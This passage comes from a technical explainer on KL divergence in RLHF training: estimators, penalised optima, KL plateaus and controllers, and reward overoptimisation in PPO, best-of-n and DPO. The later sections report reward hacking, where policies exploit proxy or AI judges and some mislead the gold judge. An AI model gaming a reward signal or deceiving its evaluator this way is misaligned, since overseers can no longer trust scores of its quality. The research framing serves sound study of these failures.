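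Researchers agree less about whether the penalty should target the KL of whole answers. With k1 in the reward, each token is penalised for all the drift that follows it in the answer. A loss computed token by token ignores those later effects, so it gives only part of the gradient of the answer's KL even when the estimator is right. Shah and colleagues recommend the full gradient as the default. Zhang and Ba argue for the token-level version in long reasoning and tool-use tasks, where thousands of tokens can follow a single one. On question answering with a search engine, WARP, an earlier method that penalises the KL of whole answers, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% for GRPO with a moving reference policy. WARP also differs from GRPO in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Shah and colleagues' like-for-like comparison, though their mathematics task didn't involve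 long chains of tool calls.

### Drift from which model

Besides KL to the reference policy, a log may contain the KL between successive policies, which TRL calls `policy/approxkl_avg`. This value can stay small throughout a run even if the policy ends far from where it started.

The other KL measures the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Large runs generate answers with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The gap widens when the trainer makes several updates on one batch, because the samples then come from an older policy. DeepSeek-V3.2's trainer measures the combined gap for each answer and leaves the answer out of the policy update if it scored below its group's average and the gap exceeds a threshold.

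Lambert says that for agents that take 20 or more turns, this mismatch has become a more pressing cause of failure than drift from the starting model. One recipe for training terminal agents had no instabilities below five turns, but they increased past ten. The mismatch can also distort the main KL curve if the trainer takes the policy's probabilities from the sampler and the reference policy's from the training software. A discrepancy of 0.002 nats per token adds 10 nats to the measured KL of a 5,000-token answer before any learning.

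The reference policy may change during training. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's recent weights. KL to such a reference measures how far the policy has moved recently, so it can stay low even as the policy moves far from the starting model.

### What to check before reading a KL curve

- **The two models.** Find out which models the metric compares and whether the reference policy is still the starting model. If it is, KL should be almost exactly zero before the first update.
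- **The unit.** Find out whether the curve shows a sum per answer or a mean per token, and plot answer length next to it.
- **The estimator.** Expect noise from k1 at low KL and rare, tall spikes from k3 at high KL.
- **The sampling settings.** Look for top-k, top-p, a minimum length, unmasked padding and a temperature that the KL formula leaves out. If the log uses k3, compute k1 on a few batches and see whether it averages below zero.
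- **The penalty.** Find out which estimator the optimiser uses and whether it sits in the reward or the loss. As a quick test, repeat a short stretch of training with β ten times larger. If KL grows just as fast, the penalty probably isn't working.

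## What makes KL level off or keep growing

With a positive β, one policy maximises the penalised reward, and its KL from the reference policy is finite. A run that reaches this policy stops drifting. With β at zero, no KL penalty limits the drift, and KL usually keeps rising. KL can also level off because a controller adjusts β or because the learning rate has decayed to nearly zero.

### The best policy under a penalty

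Take a single prompt. The penalised reward of a policy π is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the policy that maximises it, multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the penalised reward into

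β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference.

In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 1, 2 and 4. At β = 1, the reweighted values are 1.36, 2.22 and 10.92. Dividing by their sum gives the optimal policy, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.15 and 0.75. Its KL is 0.74 nats and its penalised reward is ln 14.50, or 2.67. The late policy in the earlier table had overshot this optimum, with a KL of 1.48 nats.

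At the optimum, the score minus β times the log ratio is the same for every answer. It is 1 + 1.67 for A, 2 + 0.67 for B and 4 − 1.33 for C, all equal to 2.67. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another therefore doesn't raise the objective.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. For example, suppose the score r is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference policy's answers given that they are inoffensive.

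The optimal policy's average score minus its KL penalty must be at least the reference policy's average score, since the reference policy has no penalty. Its KL therefore can't exceed the gain in average score divided by β. If a judge scores from 0 to 10 and the starting average is 6, the gain is at most 4, so with β = 0.1 the optimum lies within 40 nats of the reference. If the judge's scores have no maximum, the optimum exists only if very high scores are rare enough for Z to be finite.

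The formula also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled their reward model so that the starting model's scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives a particular β a similar meaning from one reward model to the next.

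### How much reward a given KL allows

Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/β) shifts the mean up by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². At the optimum, therefore,

gain = σ²/β, KL = σ²/(2β²), and so gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

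For σ = 1:

| β | Gain in average score | KL (nats) | Penalty, β · KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples KL, and the penalty always equals half the gain. The lower rows shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they assume that scores stay normally distributed far above the reference policy's mean, and nobody can check that by sampling. Under this assumption, fewer than one in three million of the reference policy's answers would score at least five standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 10²³ would score at least ten.

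If scores under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ · √(2 · KL). The highest penalised reward is β · ln Z, which in this case is σ²/(2β) above the starting average. So gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β) for every policy and every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where it equals σ · √(2 · KL).

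*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same limit for all scores with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, including any score with a minimum and a maximum. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, although heavier tails would loosen it. For a reward of 0 or 1, σ is at most ½, so the limit becomes √(KL/2). Raising a success rate from 30% to 80% therefore takes at least 0.5 nats of KL.

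Picking the best of several samples comes close to the limit on reward gain. Mroueh shows that choosing the highest-scored of n answers gives a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.84 for 16 answers. At that KL, the limit is a gain of 1.92σ, and the best of 16 gains 1.77σ if scores are normally distributed.

The limit applies to any score, including true quality, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes. It applies to losses as well as gains. At 0.5 nats, average quality can't have moved by more than one standard deviation. At 12.5 nats, it may have moved by as much as five, and KL doesn't show whether it rose or fell.

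### Why reward follows the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's score against the square root of KL and got a nearly straight line for much of training. When models of different sizes trained against the same reward model, their lines were roughly parallel.

Zhang and Ba's explanation starts from small changes to the policy. KL is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference, so it grows with the square of a small change. They give the formula ½ · δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the model's weights and F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to those weights. The model hasn't yet been trained on the score, so the score isn't at a maximum or minimum and changes in proportion to δ. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in score and quadruples KL.

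The three-answer example behaves this way when β is large. At β = 10 the optimum gains 0.136 points at a KL of 0.0069 nats. At β = 5 it gains 0.286 points at 0.0295 nats, which is about twice the gain for about four times the KL.

If a run gains its first point of reward at 4 nats and reward keeps growing with the square root of KL, it will reach two points at 16 nats and three at 36. So when reward rises at a steady pace, KL should accelerate, and an upward bend in the KL curve isn't by itself a sign of trouble.

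Bai and colleagues concluded that most of RLHF training stays in the region of small changes. Even a total KL of 40 nats is only 0.2 nats per token over 200 tokens. The normal-score calculation gives the same straight line without assuming small changes, so the line alone doesn't show how far the policy has moved. Korbak and colleagues (2022) listed this linear relation as something their Bayesian account didn't yet explain.

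Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh's limit has the right shape, but a real run can follow a straight line well below it, since some of the run's KL comes from changes that don't affect the score.

The relation fits the path of a single run better than it fits the final results of many runs. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, trained one-billion-parameter models with a range of penalty coefficients and plotted final score against final KL. The curves were noisy, and higher KL didn't always come with a higher score.

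In Bai and colleagues' runs, β was 0.001 and KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 points corresponds to a preference rate of only 52.5%, and they suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. The penalty is also very unlikely to have determined where KL stopped. If a policy's score rises by three points over its first 100 nats, in proportion to the square root of KL, the last nat still adds 0.015 points, 15 times the 0.001 points that the penalty subtracts per nat. The gain per nat would fall to the level of the penalty only at 22,500 nats.

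The same coefficient can have a larger effect in another setup. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to stop nonsensical and repetitive output. The reward levelled off, which the paper interpreted as a sign that the penalty was slowing learning. The two coefficients aren't on the same scale, though, because *Kevin* included the penalty in the GRPO loss, whereas Bai and colleagues subtracted theirs from a reward model's score.

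### Training without a penalty

With β at zero, the best policy gives only the highest-scored answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model, because any probability left on a second-best answer lowers the average score. As long as the policy still gives other answers, the optimiser can raise the average score by making them rarer, which usually raises KL too.

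People sometimes call KL "unbounded" in such a run, but that is loose. Trainers cap the length of answers, so the number of possible answers is finite. As the policy concentrates on the best ones, KL approaches

−ln(the reference policy's total probability of giving one of the best answers)

In the three-answer example this is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. If several answers tie for best, the formula holds only if the policy keeps them in the reference policy's proportions, and dropping some of them adds to KL. With a verifiable reward, all correct answers tie, so if the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time, a policy can solve it every time at a KL of only 1.20 nats.

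The KL limit is much higher when a learned reward model prefers one particular long answer. If the reference policy typically gives each token of that answer a probability of one half, the limit is 139 nats for 200 tokens and 1,386 nats for 2,000. On a plot, KL rising toward such a limit looks as if it will never level off.

Limiting the size of each update doesn't stop KL from growing. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance the policy moves, so 1,000 updates of 0.0001 nats each add up to about 0.1 nats if their directions are unrelated, but about 100 nats if they all point the same way. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of one to seven billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In well-tuned runs with a KL penalty against the reference policy, KL grew quickly at first and then slowly. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus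 for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy's choices, KL grew at a roughly constant rate in the smallest and largest models. In the middle-sized model, KL growth sped up even with a very tight cap on PPO's updates.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the contrast to a restoring force. A KL penalty pulls the policy back harder the further it moves from the reference, while an entropy bonus has no such effect. They ran each setting only once, but the difference was large and consistent.

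### When reward and penalty balance

With a fixed β, KL levels off once another nat would add only β points to the average score. For normally distributed scores with σ = 1, the 12.5th nat adds about 0.2 points, so a run with β = 0.2 should level off at about 12.5 nats. The plateau depends on the judge's scores, the reference policy and β, but not on true quality, so it can come before quality peaks or long after.

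*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposes an alternative to PPO, compares KL penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1 on a small model. The coefficient determined both the KL and the reward at which training converged.

A policy whose curve has flattened may still be some way from the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a classifier's rating of how positive a text was. They sampled many continuations from the starting model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best possible reward at each KL. After two million episodes, the trained policies fell well short of that estimate, and further training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs.

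After KL levels off, a developer can let it grow again by changing the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs for reasoning models, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which shrinks the updates. The remedy is to periodically replace the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the policy being trained and restart the optimiser. KL then drops to zero on the plot and starts to climb again.

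Each reset reweights the previous optimum by exp(r/β) again. If every stage converges, three stages produce the same policy as a single stage at β/3. With σ = 1 and β = 0.2, each stage ends at a logged KL of 12.5 nats. After the third stage, the policy scores 15 points above the starting model, and its KL from that model is 112.5 nats, three times the 37.5 nats obtained by adding the logged values.

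*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with lowering β in matching steps. Resets worked better, although the two methods have the same theoretical optimum. The paper attributes this to the new reference keeping the policy near the region where the reward model has worked well so far.

A moving reference, such as Zhang and Ba's running average, can make KL level off even when the reward and the KL penalty are not in balance. While the policy moves at a steady pace, the average lags behind it by a steady distance, so KL measured against the average stays flat. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, it lags by at most about 100 updates.

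### A controller that holds KL at a target

Because equal values of β could lead to different KLs, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary in some experiments. After each batch, their controller compares KL with a target:

error = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

When KL is twice the target, the error is 1, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2. β then grows by 2% per update and doubles in about 35 updates. Because of the cut-off, β grows no faster when KL is five times the target. It grows by 1% per update when KL is 10% above the target and shrinks when KL is below it. For continuations of 24 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

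Lambert says that TRL once included such a controller but has since removed it, and that most developers now use a small fixed β or none. Some recent work still uses the idea. *Pixelis* (2026), on models that reason about images, describes a controller that also accounts for how long KL has been off target and how fast it is changing. The controller tries to keep KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20, and β can range from 0.001 to 100.

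A flat KL curve in such a run shows only that the controller works, so the β curve is more informative. Once the run has settled, β equals the number of points that another nat would add to the average score. With σ = 1 and a target of 12.5 nats, β should settle near 0.2. If it later rises to 0.4 with KL still at 12.5, another nat would add twice as many points as before. The policy may have learned a new skill or a way to exploit the judge, and the developer should read some answers to find out which. If β falls to its lower limit and KL stays below the target, the judge's scores are no longer pushing the policy away from the reference.

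The controller can also make the reward fall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* describes a PPO run in which β started at 0.05 and the reward began to drop partway through. The policy had drifted so far that the growing KL penalty outweighed the score. A slow controller makes this more likely. At 2% per update, β needs about 70 updates to go from 0.05 to 0.2, and the policy can overshoot the KL target in the meantime.

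### A run that has stopped learning

In the OLMo 2 run that Lambert presents, KL stopped climbing and began to fluctuate even though β was zero, so a KL penalty cannot have been the cause. KL also flattens when updates become too small or too inconsistent in direction to move the policy.

Many trainers lower the learning rate as a run goes on, so the policy barely changes near the end, regardless of the judge's scores. Some limit each update's KL instead. One schedule in *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper reinforcement learning for language models, lowers this limit from 0.0002 to 0.00002 over 1,500 steps. For small updates, KL grows roughly with the square of the update's size, so the largest allowed update shrinks to about a third of its original size. If KL levels off under either kind of schedule, the schedule alone may be the cause.

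Loss of entropy has a similar effect. When the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, the optimiser has no better and worse answers to compare. KL equals the average of −ln π_ref over the policy's answers, minus the policy's entropy. When entropy reaches zero, KL equals −ln π_ref of the one remaining answer and stays at that value.

An entropy bonus doesn't always keep entropy stable. In a GRPO run reported in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a bonus with a fixed coefficient kept entropy stable at first, but after step 200 entropy fluctuated sharply and performance stopped improving. *Scaling Up RL* reports that a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable way to preserve entropy than the other measures tested.

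Learning can also stop because the scores no longer differ. Under GRPO, if all the answers to a prompt score the same, their advantages are all zero, so the reward doesn't push the policy in any direction. This is common with verifiable rewards. When a policy solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong. That share rises to 66% at a success rate of 95%, and to 92% at 99%. The same thing happens with prompts that the policy almost never solves. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the penalty still acts on these prompts, so KL may even drift down.

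### Telling the plateaus apart

A developer can often identify the cause from the log. If not, they can continue a copy of the run from the plateau with β halved.

| Cause of the plateau | What to look for in the log | Effect of halving β |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between reward and penalty | Scores still vary within each prompt, and the learning rate is still high | KL and score both rise to a new level |
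| Controller | β changes while KL stays near its target | KL rises briefly, then β climbs back |
| Decayed learning rate | KL between successive policies shrinks along with the learning rate | Almost none until the learning rate goes up |
| Lost entropy | Answers to the same prompt are nearly identical | The score hardly moves |
| Equal scores | Most prompts have no spread in their scores | The score hardly moves |

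If scores are roughly normal and the run was in balance, KL should roughly quadruple and the gain in score should roughly double. Reaching those levels can take as long as the original run, so checking the direction of change is more practical than waiting for the final levels.

Another test takes less compute because it uses only answers the policy has already given. At the optimum, r(y) − β · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] is the same for every answer to a prompt, a relation that Brown and colleagues build into their training algorithm token by token. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher than another should have a log ratio 10 nats higher. A developer can sample a few dozen answers to each of several prompts and plot log ratio against score. A slope near 1/β suggests a balance between reward and penalty. A much flatter slope means the policy has responded to the scores less than the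 optimal policy would, and something other than that balance has stopped it. The points will scatter in either case, because a network adjusts the probabilities of many answers at once and can't match the optimum exactly.

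## What happens to real quality as KL grows

KL can level off before quality peaks or long after. To find the peak, a researcher has to measure gold reward at many levels of KL. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and many later studies copy their design.

### The 2022 experiment

Human labels were too expensive because detecting small differences in quality takes a great many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, in place of human labellers. Given two answers to a prompt, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

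They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against two of them. Some experiments used PPO, nearly always with β at zero, and others used *best-of-n sampling*, which picks the answer with the highest proxy reward from n samples without training the policy. Afterwards they shifted every reward scale so that the starting policy's average reward was zero.

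With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Gold rewards on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

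### The curve for reinforcement learning

Because KL grows with the square of a small change to the policy, Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d = √KL. For PPO, this formula fitted best:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. A larger a makes the early gain faster, and a larger b makes the gain erode sooner. In their view, b is mostly due to unfamiliar answers, while selection for noise lowers a.

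At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero:

a − b · ln d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gold reward of b · d*. The curve returns to zero at ln d = a/b, where d is e times d* and the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In an invented example, a = 1, b = 0.4, and the proxy reward equals d. Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards grew roughly in proportion to d at high KL.

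| KL (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

Gold reward peaks near 20 nats. By 148 nats, the policy is no better than the starting model, although its proxy reward has nearly tripled since the peak.

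Gold reward stays within 5% of its maximum between 10 and 35 nats, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. Stopping too early also loses less gold reward than stopping too late by the same factor. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while stopping at four times the peak's KL keeps 61%. These last two percentages are the same for any a and b.

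However, the peak's position is very sensitive to a/b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, while raising b to 0.5 moves it to 7.4. A KL that was safe in one run may therefore not be safe in the next run with a different judge.

The formula describes the data but doesn't follow from a theory. It also fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the curve a developer can see in an ordinary run.

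### Best-of-n sampling and the limits of KL as a yardstick

For best-of-n sampling, the fitted curve is a parabola in d:

R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Real quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. The constants a and b differ from those for PPO.

The formula used earlier for the KL of best-of-n sampling comes from a short calculation. Rank the starting policy's answers by proxy reward, and let u be the share of them that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the density n · u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. KL is the average of the logarithm of that density:

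KL = ln n + (n − 1) · average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. If answers tie, the true KL is lower.

Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, a KL of about 6 nats. They then drew 60,000 samples per prompt, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data they already had.

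Ten nats of KL can be a lot of optimisation for best-of-n sampling and very little for PPO, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers from the starting policy, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Reaching 20 nats, a level that PPO runs often pass, would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO also needs more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

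The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO starts with a wider gap between the two rewards but then reaches a higher peak gold reward.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, real quality peaks later and higher. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could keep *a* the same for every proxy size, while *b* shrank steadily as the proxy grew, which by the formula shifts the peak in this way.

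More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a much higher reward.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

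Developers can also move the peak by pausing to collect new comparisons and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if d adds up across rounds and a and b stay the same. After k rounds of equal length,

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

In the invented case, two rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 80 and double the best gold reward to 3.59. The paper did not test this prediction, which must fail for very short rounds because the formula is wrong near zero KL.

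How far can a given amount of preference data take a policy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the gain in quality satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

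where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the square-root limit that also applies to proxy reward. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt.

With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3, so increasing KL beyond 13.3 nats doesn't raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as much data moves that point to 15.6 nats and raises the limit by only 8%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

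One test of the square-root law used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The training data came from 600 sampled answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired off to give up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward and held up when noise was added to the labels.

However, 13.3 nats is not a suitable target for a PPO run. The simplified model assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalise. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of sampled answers, which need less KL than PPO. The law describes gains that rise and level off, so it can't show how far quality falls after the peak.

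### A penalty that works like early stopping

In a separate set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. KL levelled off in the runs with larger penalties, but gold reward depended only on the KL a run had reached. A penalised run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL as an unpenalised one, until its KL stopped growing. The effect on gold reward was like stopping an unpenalised run early.

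This affects how to read a KL plateau. Suppose three runs follow the invented curve, and their penalties make KL level off at 5, 20 and 80 nats. All three logs show that reward has risen and KL has gone flat.

| KL at the plateau (nats) | Final gold reward | What more drift would do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | Improve the answers |
| 20 | 1.79 | Change little at first |
| 80 | 1.11 | Make the answers worse |

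The run that settled at 80 nats passed its best point at 20. If the developer saved snapshots during training, one of them is better than the final policy, but the developer can't tell which one from either training curve. A larger β would have stopped the run sooner, but the developer would need to know where the peak is to choose the right β.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, which slows the growth of KL even when β is zero. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

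The path to a given KL could also matter. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a policy passing through 10 nats partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at 10 nats. They therefore trained a separate policy to rough convergence for each value of β, instead of reading the trade-off from snapshots of a single run. The penalised runs of 2022 did differ in reward at a given KL, but only in proxy reward.

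### The same test with AI judges

The 2026 study of AI judges by Liu and colleagues is a more recent test of whether a penalty helps. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. They used its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

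When the training judge scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually received its maximum score of 9. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, much as a larger proxy did in 2022, but the fall occurred at every judge size.

To test whether a KL penalty could prevent reward hacking, Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy against the largest of these judges, using penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

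The penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward in the sweep, which supports the practical side of the 2022 result. The sweep is weaker evidence that gold reward depends on KL alone, because it compares penalty weights rather than policies at equal KL. Liu and colleagues also put the penalty in the GRPO loss, where the choice of KL estimator affects how strongly the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

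Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement score with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The policies trained on it still showed the same pattern of reward hacking.

Policies trained with reasoning judges reached high gold scores partly by misleading the gold judge too, so a rising gold curve is only as trustworthy as the gold judge. Gao and colleagues noted a related limit of their own experiment, which measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

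### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment* methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β · ln(π / π_ref), which matches the score at the optimum up to a constant for the prompt. This gives

loss = −ln σ(β · [ln(π / π_ref) for the chosen answer − ln(π / π_ref) for the rejected one])

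Quality still peaks and then falls with DPO and similar methods, which have no explicit reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithmic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

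Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then lost quality as KL kept rising. The smallest model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings and began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower for a given β and lost less quality. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

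Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results confirm the rise and fall without showing which of the two formulas from 2022 better describes the decline.

Quality falls even without a reward model because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the comparisons don't determine how the policy behaves on most answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equally often. That is true of a policy that gives each half the time, but also of one that gives C almost every time and A and B equally rarely, although the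 data contain no evidence that C is any good.

Early stopping plays a similar role in direct alignment and reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that standard direct alignment methods did best after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as KL grew. The paper proposes a version of DPO with an added penalty and compares the penalty's effect to early stopping. The penalty kept KL much lower, and quality held steady or kept improving in later passes through the data.

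### Using several judges at once

A KL penalty limits how far a run goes along the curve of gold reward against KL, while a better reward model can change the curve itself. One way to improve the reward model is to train several and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with open models in a version of the 2022 experiment. Human labellers often disagree, so they flipped a quarter of the gold labels in some experiments. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tested three ways to combine the scores:

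- the mean, which a policy can still raise by exploiting one faulty model;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus a penalty on the variance, which lowers the score of answers the five models disagree about.

Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalising variance between their scores, removed overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers (8.4 nats of KL). Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but all three methods improved final gold reward in that setting, by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

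PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 removed it without notably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed β = 0.2, and the final policy was significantly worse. This is consistent with the KL penalty acting like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to keep gold reward from falling can also stop the policy before it has improved much.

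Their KL figures are hard to compare with those from 2022, because they estimated KL with k2, which becomes inaccurate as drift grows.

An ensemble can't correct mistakes that all its members share. For each of three tasks and at several model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models five times each. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on summaries and on assistant replies. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, so they were less useful as checks on one another. The five models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all had the same pretraining.

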